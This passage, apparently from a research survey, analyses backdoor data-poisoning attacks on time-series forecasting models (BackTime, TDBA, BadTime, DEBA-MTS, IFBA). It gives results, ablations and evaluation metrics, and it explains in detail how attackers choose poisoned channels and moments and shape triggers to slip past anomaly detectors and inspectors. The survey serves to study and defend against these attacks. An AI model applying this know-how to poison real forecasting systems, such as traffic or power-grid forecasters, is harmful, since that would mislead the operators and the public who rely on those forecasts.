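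Suppose there are 15,000 other windows and 450 poisoned ones, with M = 10 and ε = 0.001. If the poisoned histories are tightly clustered around x and γσ² is 0.1, the first term is 0.37. If they are more scattered and γσ² is 2, the first term rises to 2.46, and the second term grows too. Tighter clustering and more poisoned windows therefore both guarantee a forecast closer to the target. Natural look-alikes increase ε and weaken the guarantee.

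Nguyen and colleagues conclude that successful backdoors tend to produce tight clusters of similar windows. The bound alone doesn't establish this, because it is only an upper limit on the error. If the poisoned windows are scattered, the guarantee is weaker, but the attack may still succeed. Neural networks are also not kernel regressors, although theory suggests that they can behave like them under some conditions.

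Measurements on poisoned series show that current attacks repeat their triggers and target patterns closely. Obioma and colleagues calculated the correlation between the triggers at different events in the same channel, where 1 means an identical shape. For BackTime, the median was 0.99 on PEMS03 and 0.78 on Electricity. The target patterns had a correlation of 1.00 on every dataset, because both BackTime and TDBA reuse one shape and change only its starting level. By comparison, clean stretches of PEMS03 at the same time on consecutive days had a correlation of about 0.2.

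Yet BackTime was more effective on Electricity than on PEMS03, even though its triggers were less alike on Electricity, so trigger similarity can't be the only factor. The bound concerns whole histories, and Electricity's regular daily cycles may make the rest of each history more alike.

Nguyen and colleagues provide a more direct test with an attack designed to evade their own defence. They changed BackTime to penalise strong correlation between poisoned windows. On PEMS03, the attack error (the mean absolute error between the triggered forecast and the target pattern) rose from 14.2 to 15.3. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. The error on clean inputs rose by almost the same proportion, from 17.6 to 18.8, so the models may have become worse at forecasting in general. The researchers also changed the attack to encourage poisoned histories to be predictable from their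 futures, which may have contributed to the rise in attack error.

### Removing parts of the poison

To find out which parts of a poison matter, Obioma and colleagues removed the trigger, the shared target and the synchrony between channels in turn. They attacked 107 channels of PEMS03 and trained FEDformer on each altered poison. They tested BackTime's own poison and one whose target patterns had different shapes but a shared lift (they raised the readings by the same average amount). The table gives the implanted effects.

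| Poison in the training data | BackTime's target pattern | Shared lift with varied shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| Trigger removed | 0.745 | 0.652 |
| Trigger kept, planted target removed | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| Trigger kept, shared lift removed but varied shapes kept | – | 0.025 |
| Trigger and shared lift removed, varied shapes kept | – | 0.085 |
| Channels poisoned at different times | 0.083 | 0.048 |
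| Channels poisoned at different times, trigger removed | – | 0.057 |

The results without a shared target fit Proposition 1 well. When natural readings followed the trigger, the model learned almost nothing. It learned no more from varied shapes without a shared lift, as expected if the variation averages out.

The attack success rate was still 0.745 when the poison contained no trigger. This rate is measured on test windows that contain the trigger, so the model produced the target pattern in response to a trigger it had never seen during training.

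Some triggers affect even models trained on clean data, since an unusual movement in the history can change any forecast. But this effect is too small to explain the attack's success. BackTime's triggers had an average effect of only 0.115 on these models across all datasets and forecasters.

The partial windows are a more likely explanation. Even without a trigger, six windows per event have a history that ends with the first part of the target pattern and a future that contains the rest. They train the model to continue the pattern after a sudden joint movement in the 107 attacked channels. At test time, the trigger is also a sudden joint movement in those channels, optimised by the attacker to produce the target forecast, so the model may respond as though the pattern had begun. The published experiment does not settle whether this explanation is correct, but inserting an unrelated movement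 of the same size would test it.

Whatever the mechanism, searching a training series only for triggers could miss a poison that works. If the explanation is right, a backdoored forecaster may respond to the attacker's exact trigger and to many other signals that resemble the start of the target pattern.

The weak effect of 0.083 when the channels were poisoned at different times probably has a related cause. FEDformer combines the readings of all channels at each step before it processes them. When 107 channels contain the trigger at once, the combined signal changes sharply. When the events are staggered, other channels are behaving normally or are partway through their own events. At an injection rate of 3%, about 30 of the 107 channels would be mid-event at any step, so the model would have no clear signal to connect with a particular target. If the test windows had the trigger in all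 attacked channels at once, they would also have looked quite unlike the training data. Further tests with events at random times in each channel gave similarly small effects of 0.039 and 0.045.

Some backdoors don't need synchrony, though. When the attacker poisoned only one channel, FEDformer still showed an average implanted effect of 0.24 on PEMS03 and 0.51 on Electricity. PatchTST, a Transformer, forecasts each channel from that channel's history alone, so it can't use triggers in other channels, yet BackTime's standard poison still had an effect of 0.67 on PEMS03. Staggering the events should therefore protect this type of forecaster much less, but the published tests of staggered poison used only FEDformer.

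## Choosing the moments, channels and trigger shape

An attacker has to choose which channels to poison, when to poison them and what shape the trigger should take. BackTime (Lin et al., NeurIPS 2024) was the first method for doing this with forecasting models, and later attacks build on it. Liu and colleagues added delayed targets, and Xiang and colleagues attacked long-horizon forecasts, where the influence of a short trigger fades quickly.

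### Channels

In BackTime, the attacker names the channels whose forecasts should change, with no rule for choosing them. This makes sense if the goal is to make the model forecast a false traffic jam on a particular road. In *Mind the Intention*, the attacker selects the channels whose attack does the most harm to the electricity network's operation, either by attacking each one alone and ranking the results or by building the set one channel at a time, adding the most harmful one at each step.

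Some channels are harder to attack than others. In one test by Obioma and colleagues, two attackers divided six channels of the Weather dataset between them and poisoned them separately. When the trigger was present, one attacker's target pattern appeared almost every time, but the other's appeared in only 3% of cases, about as often as without a trigger. The channels in Weather measure different things, such as air pressure, rain and wind, which may explain the gap. On PEMS03, where every channel is a vehicle count, both attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time.

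### Moments

To choose when to poison the data, the attacker trains a forecaster on the clean series and records its error at each time step. The attacker then places the poisoning events where the error is largest.

Lin and colleagues based this rule on an experiment with PEMS03. They sorted the time steps by a clean model's error, divided them into ten equal groups, and applied the same simple backdoor attack to one group at a time. The attack worked better in the groups where the clean model had forecast badly.

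A plausible explanation is that recent readings are a poor guide to the future at these moments, so the model learns no strong rule from the natural windows. When recent readings predict the future well, the model does learn such a rule, and the poisoned windows have to override it.

The rule probably also favours busy hours. Errors on traffic data are measured in vehicles per step, so they tend to be larger when traffic is heavier. Something similar could explain why BackTime's events on Electricity clustered in one part of the day.

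The ten-group experiment covered only one dataset, and the best moments seem to differ between datasets. Obioma and colleagues tried placing BackTime's events at moments when the attacked channels were already moving together. They limited the attacker to 10% of the channels and 1% of the time steps, and used FEDformer as the victim model. The new timing raised the implanted effect from 0.11 to 0.59 on PEMS03 but reduced it from 0.89 to 0.01 on Electricity. Timing can therefore determine whether a small amount of poisoning works at all, and BackTime's rule for choosing moments is not always the best one.

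### The trigger generator

BackTime computes each trigger from the readings just before it, using a small graph neural network. This type of network processes items together with the connections between them. Here the items are the attacked channels, and the connections reflect how strongly the channels are correlated. For each channel, the network combines the channel's recent readings with those of connected channels and outputs the trigger's four values.

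The connections between detectors help make the trigger plausible. Readings from two detectors on the same road normally rise and fall together, so a trigger that sharply raised one and left the other unchanged would look odd, even if each reading was unremarkable by itself.

Two restrictions keep the trigger inconspicuous. A cap on its amplitude prevents any value from moving more than a set amount from the last clean reading. A penalty that grows as the trigger's average deviation moves away from zero encourages triggers that fluctuate above and below that reading.

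The trigger in the traffic example above was 63, 57, 64 and 58, after a last clean reading of 60. The deviations from 60 are +3, −3, +4 and −2, which average +0.5, so the penalty is small. Four readings of 63 would stay within the same cap, but their deviations would average +3, so the penalty would be much larger. A brief fluctuation looks more like ordinary noise than a sustained shift does. The anomaly detectors that Lin and colleagues tried mostly missed the poison.

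### Training the generator

The attacker needs a trigger that will steer a model trained on data containing that trigger. The problem is circular because changing the trigger changes the training data and therefore the model, which may then respond best to a different trigger.

Lin and colleagues treat this as a two-level optimisation problem. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the generator parameters φ that minimise

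A(θ*(φ), φ) + λ × Z(φ), where θ*(φ) is the θ that minimises F(θ, φ)

θ denotes the surrogate model's parameters. F is the surrogate's ordinary forecasting error on a series poisoned with the generator's triggers. A is the distance between the surrogate's forecasts and the target pattern when the trigger is present, with soft-identification weights that make partial windows count less. Z is the penalty on triggers that don't average to zero, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

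The condition on the right represents the victim, who trains a model normally on whatever data they receive, and the expression on the left represents the attacker, who can influence that model only through the data.

An exact solution would require fully training a surrogate after every small change to the generator, so BackTime's attacker alternates between training the surrogate and adjusting the generator. The attacker first trains the surrogate on the current poisoned series for a while, then adjusts the generator to move the surrogate's triggered forecasts closer to the target pattern. The attacker writes the new triggers into the series and trains the surrogate further. The attacker ends up with a poisoned series to hand over and a generator to produce triggers for the live attack, and no longer needs the surrogate.

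With this shortcut, the attacker fits the triggers to one surrogate while that surrogate is still training. The victim will train a model from scratch, perhaps of a different type, so the triggers may work less well on it than on the surrogate.

### How well BackTime works

Lin and colleagues tested BackTime on five datasets (PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS08, Weather and ETTm1) and attacked three forecasting models, FEDformer, Autoformer and TimesNet. They used the standard injection rates of 3% of time steps and 30% of channels.

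As reported earlier, BackTime halved the attack error on PEMS03 and raised the clean error by about 6%. These results show that the whole attack works, but not how much the trigger generator contributes. Measuring that requires comparing BackTime with attacks that use simpler triggers.

Lin and colleagues compared BackTime's trigger generator with several alternatives. One used random triggers. Another, called Inverse, ran a forecasting model in reverse to predict the readings that would have come before the target pattern, then used them as the trigger. With FEDformer on PEMS03, the attack error was 15.70 for random triggers and 14.05 for BackTime, about 10% lower. On PEMS04, Inverse did as well as BackTime, so the generator wasn't necessary for a working backdoor.

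Nguyen and colleagues later made an independent comparison while working on defences. They planted a fixed random trigger in the style of Gu and colleagues' street-sign attack and averaged the results over FEDformer, TimesNet and the newer SimpleTM. The table gives the attack errors without any defence.

| Dataset | Fixed random trigger | BackTime | BackTime's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.77 | 14.20 | −20% |
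| ETTm1 | 1.059 | 0.805 | −24% |
| Weather | 14.99 | 15.91 | +6% |

BackTime came closer to the target on PEMS03 and ETTm1. The fixed trigger came slightly closer on Weather, but BackTime's clean error there was 4% lower. On PEMS03, the clean errors were nearly the same, at 17.63 with the fixed trigger and 17.61 with BackTime.

### Fewer events and fewer channels

BackTime still succeeded when Lin and colleagues halved the temporal injection rate to 1.5%. On PEMS03, that rate amounts to about 235 injection events, which alter at most 16.5% of the readings in each attacked channel.

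Obioma and colleagues also reduced the number of attacked channels, again with FEDformer as the victim model. On PEMS03, the implanted effect was 0.81 with 30% of the channels attacked, 0.58 with 10% and 0.61 with 5%. On Electricity, it was still 0.93 with 5% of the channels, or 16 customers. On Weather, where 5% is a single channel, it dropped to 0.32.

Reducing both rates at once weakened the attack on PEMS03 much more than reducing either alone. Either restriction alone left an effect of at least 0.58, but the two together, as in the timing test, left only 0.11. The same combination still worked well on Electricity, perhaps because that dataset's customers follow similar daily cycles, so a few planted events would stand out more. An injection rate that is harmless in one series can evidently be enough in another, so there is no general threshold below which poison is safe.

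### DEBA-MTS and IFBA

Two attacks published in 2026 replace BackTime's rules for choosing moments and channels, and also produce their triggers differently.

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues developed DEBA-MTS. As Obioma and colleagues describe it, the attacker chooses both the channels and the stretches of time with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The choice depends on the reconstruction error, which measures how poorly the network reproduces a given stretch. Unlike BackTime, which selects moments by how hard they are to forecast, DEBA-MTS doesn't need a forecaster to make the selection. It then writes the same fixed trigger at every event, followed by a target pattern of the kind BackTime uses.

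In IFBA, by Li, Yu and colleagues, the attacker chooses which channels and times to poison by their spectral consistency, rather than by forecasting or reconstruction error. The spectrum of a series describes how much of its variation occurs at each frequency, such as a daily cycle or a rapid fluctuation between readings. A recurrent neural network, which processes readings one at a time and keeps a running summary of earlier ones, then generates a trigger to suit each context. As in BackTime, the target pattern starts from a preceding reading.

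Obioma and colleagues tested both attacks on the same datasets as BackTime. The table compares their implanted effects in FEDformer and PatchTST.

| Victim and dataset | DEBA-MTS (fixed trigger) | IFBA (context-dependent trigger) | BackTime (context-dependent trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer, PEMS03 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| FEDformer, PEMS04 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| FEDformer, PEMS08 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
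| FEDformer, Weather | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| PatchTST, PEMS03 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| PatchTST, PEMS04 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| PatchTST, PEMS08 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| PatchTST, Weather | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In FEDformer, DEBA-MTS's fixed trigger was about as effective as BackTime's generated triggers, and more effective than IFBA's on every dataset. On Electricity, which the table omits, the effect was 0.998 for DEBA-MTS and 0.91 for IFBA.

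In FEDformer on PEMS03, IFBA's triggers succeeded almost as often as those of DEBA-MTS, with attack success rates of 0.92 and 0.93. IFBA's implanted effect was lower mainly because this measure subtracts the cases in which the poisoned model's forecast is closer to the target than to the true future even without the trigger. These made up 28% of cases for IFBA and 13% for DEBA-MTS. Obioma and colleagues also had to write their own version of IFBA from its published algorithm, while they ran DEBA-MTS from its released code, so the original IFBA may perform somewhat differently.

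The fixed trigger worked less well in PatchTST. It had almost no effect on PEMS04 and PEMS08, where both attacks with context-dependent triggers still worked. This is probably because PatchTST has to detect the trigger in one channel at a time, so the exact shape matters more than in FEDformer, which can respond to a simultaneous movement in dozens of channels. However, this doesn't explain why the fixed trigger worked fairly well in PatchTST on PEMS03.

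BackTime also had an advantage in this comparison, because Obioma and colleagues created a separate BackTime poison for each type of victim. For DEBA-MTS and IFBA, they trained the different victims on the same poisoned series. The three attacks also choose different channels and moments, so the table can't isolate the effect of the trigger.

### How much trigger optimisation adds

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison on PEMS03 comes closest to directly testing how much it helps to generate a new trigger for each event. They adapted FreqBack, a frequency-based attack on classifiers, to optimise one trigger that the attacker uses everywhere, and compared it with a fixed random trigger and with BackTime, which generates a new trigger for each event. The attack error was 17.77 with the fixed random trigger, 14.68 with the single optimised trigger and 14.20 with BackTime. Optimising a single trigger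 therefore accounted for 3.09 of the 3.57 reduction in error, and generating a new one for each event added only 0.48.

One possible reason is that BackTime's generator often produces nearly the same trigger shape, although it can produce a different one each time. Its triggers on PEMS03 are highly correlated, and Obioma and colleagues found similar median correlations, from 0.96 to 0.99, on PEMS04, PEMS08 and Weather, although the triggers varied more for some victims. Correlation doesn't measure the size of the trigger, so the generator may still adjust the size to the context.

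Even the random trigger reduced attack error by roughly five-sixths as much as BackTime did. This estimate uses the average attack error of Lin and colleagues' clean models on PEMS03, 35.62, as the starting point for Nguyen and colleagues' results. It is approximate because the two groups tested slightly different sets of models. It fits the earlier finding that BackTime's poison worked almost as well without any triggers in the training data.

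The shape of the trigger can matter much more when the attacker can poison only a small part of the data. With 10% of the channels and 1% of the time steps poisoned, BackTime's usual trigger had an effect of 0.11 in FEDformer on PEMS03, while a smoother version reached 0.48. On Electricity, the smoother trigger did worse, at 0.61 compared with 0.89 for the usual one. BackTime's optimisation therefore didn't reliably find the most effective shape.

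With the usual amount of poison, optimising the trigger typically brings the forecast 10% to 25% closer to the target on traffic and transformer data, but may not help on weather data. It appears to help more against models such as PatchTST that treat each channel separately. Against FEDformer and similar models, an attacker could plant an effective backdoor with one fixed trigger shape, without training a trigger generator or reading live data to compute each trigger.

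## Delayed and long-range target patterns

BackTime's target pattern must begin immediately after the trigger, at the same step in every attacked channel. Lin and colleagues tested BackTime only on 12-step forecasts. Two later attacks relax these limits. TDBA, which Liu and colleagues published in March 2026, lets the attacker choose a separate delay for each channel. BadTime, which Xiang and colleagues first posted in August 2025, works on forecasts of up to 720 steps.

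### Planting a pattern that starts later

In the traffic example, the trigger occupied steps 101 to 104 and the target pattern began at step 105. With a delay of two steps, the attacker leaves the readings at steps 105 and 106 unchanged and writes the seven-step pattern at steps 107 to 113. Another detector could have a trigger at the same time but a delay of five steps, which puts its pattern at steps 110 to 116. Five is the longest delay possible with a 12-step horizon, because a later pattern would run past the end of the forecast.

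A delay between the trigger and the target pattern gives the model more complete examples to learn from. An event without a delay produces only one, while a delay of two steps produces three, in the windows whose predictions start at steps 105, 106 and 107. In each successive window, the trigger is one step further in the past and the pattern is one step closer, so the distance between them stays the same.

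The delay varies from event to event. If the trigger always looked the same, the history would not indicate when the pattern would start. A model trained with squared error would then forecast the average of the planted futures. The example pattern raises the count by up to 24 vehicles, but its average over six equally likely delays covers the whole hour and peaks at 15 vehicles above normal. An attacker who wants the full pattern at a chosen time therefore needs triggers that vary with the delay.

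### Putting the start time into the trigger

TDBA's trigger generator receives the intended delay as a set of weights, one for each possible delay. For an intended delay δ, the weight of a possible delay d is

w(d) = exp(−(d − δ)² / (2σ²)) / Z

where σ controls how widely the weights spread and Z makes them add up to 1. This is a bell curve centred on the intended delay. Liu and colleagues set σ to 1, which gives these weights for two channels with different delays:

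| Possible delay (steps) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A, intended delay 2 | 0.054 | 0.243 | 0.401 | 0.243 | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| Channel B, intended delay 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.077 | 0.346 | 0.570 |

With the smoothed signal, neighbouring delays have similar weights. This probably helps the generator produce similar triggers for them, so that a small mistake moves the pattern by only a step or so. A signal that is 1 at the intended delay and 0 everywhere else would be simpler, but the signals for delays of two and three steps would then differ as much as those for zero and five.

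The first version of the attack, TDBA-GCN, adapts BackTime's graph neural network. It combines the recent readings of related channels, combines their position weights in the same way, and adds the two results, so the four trigger values depend on both.

The second version, TDBA-Inv, generates triggers with a reversed forecasting model, like the Inverse trigger described earlier, but also gives that model the position weights. The model's input includes the readings around the target pattern. In a live attack, those readings would not exist yet, so the attacker would have to estimate them. If the experiments used the recorded readings instead, TDBA-Inv's results are better than a live attacker could expect.

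While training either generator, the attacker measures the surrogate's error with two separate terms. One compares the forecast with the target pattern at the steps and channels where the pattern belongs, and the other compares the rest of the forecast with the ordinary readings. BackTime's training has no separate term for the rest of the forecast. TDBA also gives less weight to events with long delays.

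### How accurately TDBA places the pattern

Liu and colleagues tested TDBA on Weather, three PEMS datasets and ETTh1, the hourly version of ETT. They used BackTime's standard injection rates but chose the attacked channels separately for each event. They used FEDformer as the surrogate and TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer as the victims. The paper is inconsistent about timing, since its method places events where the surrogate forecasts badly, but its experimental protocol describes choosing the times at random.

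For each test window, the researchers drew a random delay for every attacked channel. They measured error as the distance between the forecast and the target pattern, counting only the steps and channels where the pattern should appear. The table gives the average error across the three victim models. The Manhattan trigger copies the readings that preceded the stretch of training data most similar to the target pattern.

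| Dataset | Random trigger | Manhattan | BackTime | TDBA-Inv | TDBA-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 13.42 | 7.39 | 23.22 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| PEMS03 | 23.26 | 18.61 | 22.04 | 19.72 | 17.21 |
| PEMS04 | 32.04 | 38.54 | 30.75 | 27.40 | 27.85 |
| PEMS08 | 27.33 | 32.58 | 25.10 | 17.79 | 17.52 |
| ETTh1 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 2.22 | 2.90 |

On Weather, TDBA-Inv's error was 3.48, compared with 23.22 for BackTime. But BackTime is a weak baseline there because it did worse than a random trigger. TDBA-Inv's error was roughly half that of the Manhattan trigger. The gains were much smaller on PEMS03, where TDBA-GCN's error was 22% lower than BackTime's but only 8% lower than the Manhattan trigger's. The Manhattan trigger also did better than TDBA-Inv on that dataset.

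BackTime was also at a disadvantage in this test. The researchers trained a separate BackTime generator for each delay, with the same delay in every channel, and averaged the results. Because the test delays were random, a generator trained for one delay would match the requested delay in only about one case in six. The comparison shows that TDBA is better at placing a pattern at a requested delay than an attack that cannot adjust its delay, but it does not show that TDBA plants a stronger backdoor. Obioma and colleagues later measured a much weaker effect for TDBA than for BackTime.

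TDBA-Inv succeeded on Weather, but its average clean error was 15.63, compared with 10.69 for BackTime, mainly because TimesNet became much less accurate. TDBA-GCN came almost as close to the target with a clean error of 10.81, so it would be harder to notice. When the trigger was present, its error outside the attacked positions was 11.59 on Weather and 18.46 on PEMS03, about the same as BackTime's.

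The advantage also depended on the shape of the pattern. For a steadily rising pattern on PEMS03, with Autoformer as the victim model, the error was 17.70 for TDBA-GCN, 17.73 for the Manhattan trigger and 20.04 for BackTime. TDBA-Inv had the highest error, 23.33, among the attacks that target this pattern with an optimised trigger.

### Removing the position information

To test whether the position weights matter, Liu and colleagues removed them from both versions of TDBA. The error at the attacked positions rose from 18.25 to 35.34 for TDBA-Inv and from 16.94 to 30.64 for TDBA-GCN. The forecast also became less accurate elsewhere, especially for TDBA-GCN, where the error rose from 17.40 to 26.44. When they removed the specialised training loss instead, the error at the attacked positions rose to 29.48 for TDBA-Inv and 28.99 for TDBA-GCN.

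Losing information about the delay can't fully explain why TDBA performed so much worse without its position weights. The figures for the complete attack match those for Autoformer on PEMS03, where BackTime scored 18.28 and a fixed random trigger scored 25.79. Both did better than TDBA without its position weights, even though neither gives the model any information about the delay. The generator may have trained badly without an input it was designed to use.

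It is also not entirely clear how the triggers encode the delay. In Obioma and colleagues' reproduction of the attack on PEMS03, triggers at different events in the same channel had a median correlation of 1.00, even though their delays differed. Their shapes were nearly identical, so any information about the delay had to be in their size or overall level. On Weather, where TDBA's advantage was largest, the correlation was 0.81, so the shapes varied more.

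In these experiments, the longest delay on traffic data was 25 minutes, so the delays of half an hour or more in the rush-hour attack described earlier are untested.

### Why long forecasts are harder to attack

With hourly data, a 720-step forecast covers 30 days. Xiang and colleagues identify two obstacles to attacking forecasts this long. The first is that the trigger's influence fades further into the forecast. A few unusual readings can easily change the forecast for the next hour, but the forecast for three weeks later depends more on regular cycles and the general level of the series.

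The second obstacle is that the poisoned values make up very little of the training data. In BadTime's standard setting, the attacker poisons 10% of the windows and attacks one channel. ETTh1 has seven channels, so the attacked channel in the poisoned windows supplies only 1.4% of the future values in training. On Electricity, with 321 channels, the share is 0.03%. Ordinary training averages the error over all these values, so the model can reach a low average error while learning little from the poisoned ones.

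The signal is sparse mainly because the attacker targets a single channel. Forecast length contributes less to this second obstacle than the paper suggests. BadTime's target pattern always fills about the first 55% of the forecast, close to the 7 of 12 steps in BackTime, so a longer forecast also contains more planted values.

### Keeping a short trigger effective

In BadTime, the attacker divides the trigger between channels that influence the attacked channel. A graph attention network, which assigns a weight to each connection between channels, ranks them by that influence. The main experiments use two trigger channels and alter 14 of the 96 readings in each channel's history. The attacked channel is usually one of the two, since its own past affects its forecast most. Dividing the trigger changes fewer readings in any one channel, and someone who investigates the strange forecast by looking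 only at the attacked channel's history will miss part of the trigger.

The attacker also places each piece of the trigger according to a lag already present in the data. Warm weather, for example, may raise electricity demand several hours later. For each trigger channel, the attacker finds the lag at which that channel's earlier readings correlate most strongly with later readings in the attacked channel. If that lag is 20 steps, the 14 altered readings start 20 steps before the forecast and end seven steps before it. If the strongest correlation is immediate, they go at the end of the history, as in BackTime. This placement is meant to exploit a delayed relationship that the model may already learn because it helps predict the attacked channel.

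The attacker copies the trigger's starting values from readings that preceded a stretch resembling the target pattern, much as in the Manhattan trigger. The attacker then alternates between training the model and adjusting the trigger, penalizing abrupt jumps and values outside the channel's normal range.

### Making rare examples count

In BadTime, the attacker poisons some windows whose real future resembles the target pattern and others whose real future is very different. If the attacker used only one of these kinds, the model could learn to associate the pattern with other features those windows share instead of with the trigger. When the two kinds are mixed, the trigger is the most obvious feature the poisoned windows have in common.

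The tests only partly support this reasoning. With TimesNet on ETTh1, the attack error was 0.300 with an equal mixture of similar and dissimilar windows, 0.333 with only dissimilar ones and 0.372 with only similar ones. The first two results varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between training runs, so the mixture's advantage over dissimilar windows alone may be chance. Windows chosen at random gave the worst result, 0.408, although they should also have had little in common except the trigger. Extreme examples may help for another reason, perhaps because a very different real future forces the model to rely on the trigger.

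The last remedy changes the training itself. Instead of averaging all errors together, the attacker computes three separate averages:

loss = a × (error on clean windows) + b × (error on the attacked channel in poisoned windows) + c × (error on the other channels in poisoned windows)

The weights a, b and c determine how much each average counts, regardless of how many examples it contains. In the standard setting on ETTh1, the attacked channel in poisoned windows receives about 17% of the total weight, compared with 1.4% in an ordinary average. The third term helps keep the trigger from affecting other forecasts.

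An attacker who only supplies data can't do this, so BadTime is more than data poisoning and needs the outsourced-training setting described earlier. Control of training also lets the attacker edit windows one at a time, adding the trigger and target pattern to a selected window while overlapping windows keep the original readings. This isn't possible when the series itself is poisoned.

### How well BadTime works

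In the October 2026 revision, Xiang and colleagues tested BadTime with 96-step forecasts on seven datasets, which were Electricity, Weather, the daily exchange rates of eight currencies and four versions of ETT. The six victim models were Autoformer, TimesNet, iTransformer, Mamba, TSMixer and TimeMixer. Mamba processes a series in order while updating an internal state, and TSMixer and TimeMixer use simple layers that combine information across time and channels.

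The errors are measured on standardised data, where 1 equals one standard deviation of the channel. The attack error covers the whole forecast for the attacked channel. It compares the first part with the target pattern and the rest with the true future, so ordinary forecasting mistakes also contribute to it.

BadTime had a lower attack error than BackTime in all 42 combinations of dataset and model. The average attack error was 0.288 for BadTime, 0.673 for BackTime and about 0.725 for models trained on clean data, so BackTime had moved the forecasts only slightly towards the target. BadTime raised the average clean error by 0.7%. iTransformer was the easiest model to attack, with an average attack error of 0.189, and Autoformer the hardest, with 0.400.

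BackTime partly worked on these longer forecasts, even though its earlier tests had stopped at 12 steps. With TimeMixer as the victim, it reduced the average attack error from 0.700 to 0.565, and with TSMixer from 0.788 to 0.609.

The comparison also favours BadTime because its attacker adjusts two loss weights for each dataset and model while watching training. BadTime's lower attack error therefore reflects both a better trigger and greater control over the victim model.

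To test longer forecasts, the researchers attacked TimesNet on ETTh1. The table gives the attack errors.

| Horizon (steps) | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | BadTime as a share of the clean model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 | 43% |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 | 55% |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 | 52% |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 | 53% |

BadTime's attack error rose by half, from 0.336 to 0.505, as the forecast horizon grew, so the attack did not fully overcome the fading of the trigger's influence. Most of the increase came between 96 and 192 steps. Beyond 192 steps, the attack error stayed at just over half the clean model's error. At 720 steps, the target pattern was 396 steps long, or more than 16 days of hourly data. These results are strong evidence that a short trigger can affect a distant forecast, but they come from one model on one dataset.

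BadTime's target pattern always starts at the first predicted step, so neither attack has been shown to produce a pattern that begins hours or days into a long forecast. A delayed attack on an evening peak would require such a pattern.

### Which parts of BadTime matter

Xiang and colleagues also removed or replaced each part of the attack in turn, again using TimesNet on ETTh1 with a 96-step horizon. The table gives averages over three training runs.

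| Version of the attack | Attack error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 0.312 | – |
| Poisoned windows chosen at random | 0.408 | 31% |
| Trigger placed at random times | 0.435 | 39% |
| Trigger placed at the end of the history | 0.445 | 43% |
| Starting trigger never adjusted | 0.502 | 61% |
| Fixed random trigger | 0.525 | 68% |
| Ordinary training loss | 0.561 | 80% |
| Trigger channels chosen at random | 0.589 | 89% |

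The choice of trigger channels made the largest difference, but this doesn't show that dividing the trigger helps. Two channels chosen at random from seven would include the attacked channel only 29% of the time, so random choice may have done poorly mostly because it left that channel out. In a separate test, the attack error was 0.363 with the trigger in one channel and 0.336 with it in two, a difference about as large as the usual variation between training runs. Spreading the same total trigger length over five channels raised the error to 0.448.

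The evidence for the lag is better. Placing the trigger at the natural lag worked clearly better than placing it at random, but placing it at the end of the history did not. An inspector who examined only the latest readings before a suspicious long-range forecast could therefore miss the trigger.

The special training loss accounts for roughly half of BadTime's effect in this test. The attack error was 0.781 for a clean model, 0.561 for an attack with the ordinary loss and 0.312 for the complete attack. The ordinary-loss version also edited individual windows, so an attack that poisons the series instead might be less effective.

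The attack also weakened when it targeted more channels. The error was 0.336 with one of the seven channels attacked and 0.512 with five. Poisoning fewer windows had less effect, and the attack still worked when only 1% were poisoned.

Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented BadTime for their work on defences and tested it on PEMS03 with short forecasts. Without a defence, its attack error averaged 20.9, compared with 14.2 for BackTime, and its clean error was 21.7, compared with 17.6. They used BadTime's default settings and did not tune it for this dataset, so the original attack might do better. But the result gives no reason to expect BadTime's advantage on long forecasts to carry over to short ones.

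## Measuring whether a backdoor has been planted

A forecast can be close to the target pattern even when the model has no backdoor. The true future may have resembled the pattern, or the model may have made an ordinary error that brought the forecast closer to it. The trigger may also have changed the forecast of a model that never saw poisoned data. Not all of the usual measures rule out these explanations, which accounts for much of the disagreement about how strong the published attacks are.

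### Clean error and attack error

Lin and colleagues judged BackTime by two averages, and later papers use versions of both. Clean error is the mean absolute error between the forecast and the true future values on inputs without a trigger. A low value means the model still forecasts well. Attack error is the mean absolute error between the forecast and the target pattern on inputs with the trigger, and a low value is supposed to mean that the attack works.

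The traffic example shows how attack error can be misleading. The target pattern was 66, 72, 78, 84, 78, 72 and 66 vehicles over seven steps. The table compares three forecasts for those steps.

| Case | Forecast | True future | Error against target | Error against true future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, traffic really rises | 65, 70, 75, 80, 79, 74, 69 | 64, 70, 77, 82, 80, 75, 70 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
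| Backdoored model with trigger, quiet road | 64, 68, 72, 76, 72, 68, 64 | 62, 61, 59, 60, 58, 57, 59 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Clean model expects a rise that doesn't come | 65, 70, 75, 80, 79, 74, 69 | 62, 61, 59, 60, 58, 57, 59 | 2.3 | 13.7 |

Only the forecast in the middle row comes from a backdoor, yet it has the highest error against the target. In the top row, the target happens to resemble the traffic that followed, so an accurate forecast is close to the target even without a backdoor.

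Attack error also depends heavily on which channels the attacker chose, because it is measured in the units of the series. On Electricity, Obioma and colleagues measured an average attack error of 1,505 for BackTime with 96 customers attacked. In another test, where only one poisoned customer remained, the error was 96,772. That attack still succeeded more than half the time, so this customer's readings must be far larger than most. Attack error is therefore hard to interpret without the error of an unaffected model on the same channel.

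### Attack success rate and implanted effect

Obioma and colleagues replace the distance to the target with a comparison of two distances. For each test window and each attacked channel, let ŷ be the triggered forecast, p the target pattern with its starting level added, and y the true future. The attack succeeds if

|ŷ₁ − p₁| + … + |ŷ_k − p_k| < |ŷ₁ − y₁| + … + |ŷ_k − y_k|

where the sums cover only the k steps that the target pattern occupies. The attack success rate is the share of all pairs of window and channel for which this holds, and ties count as failures.

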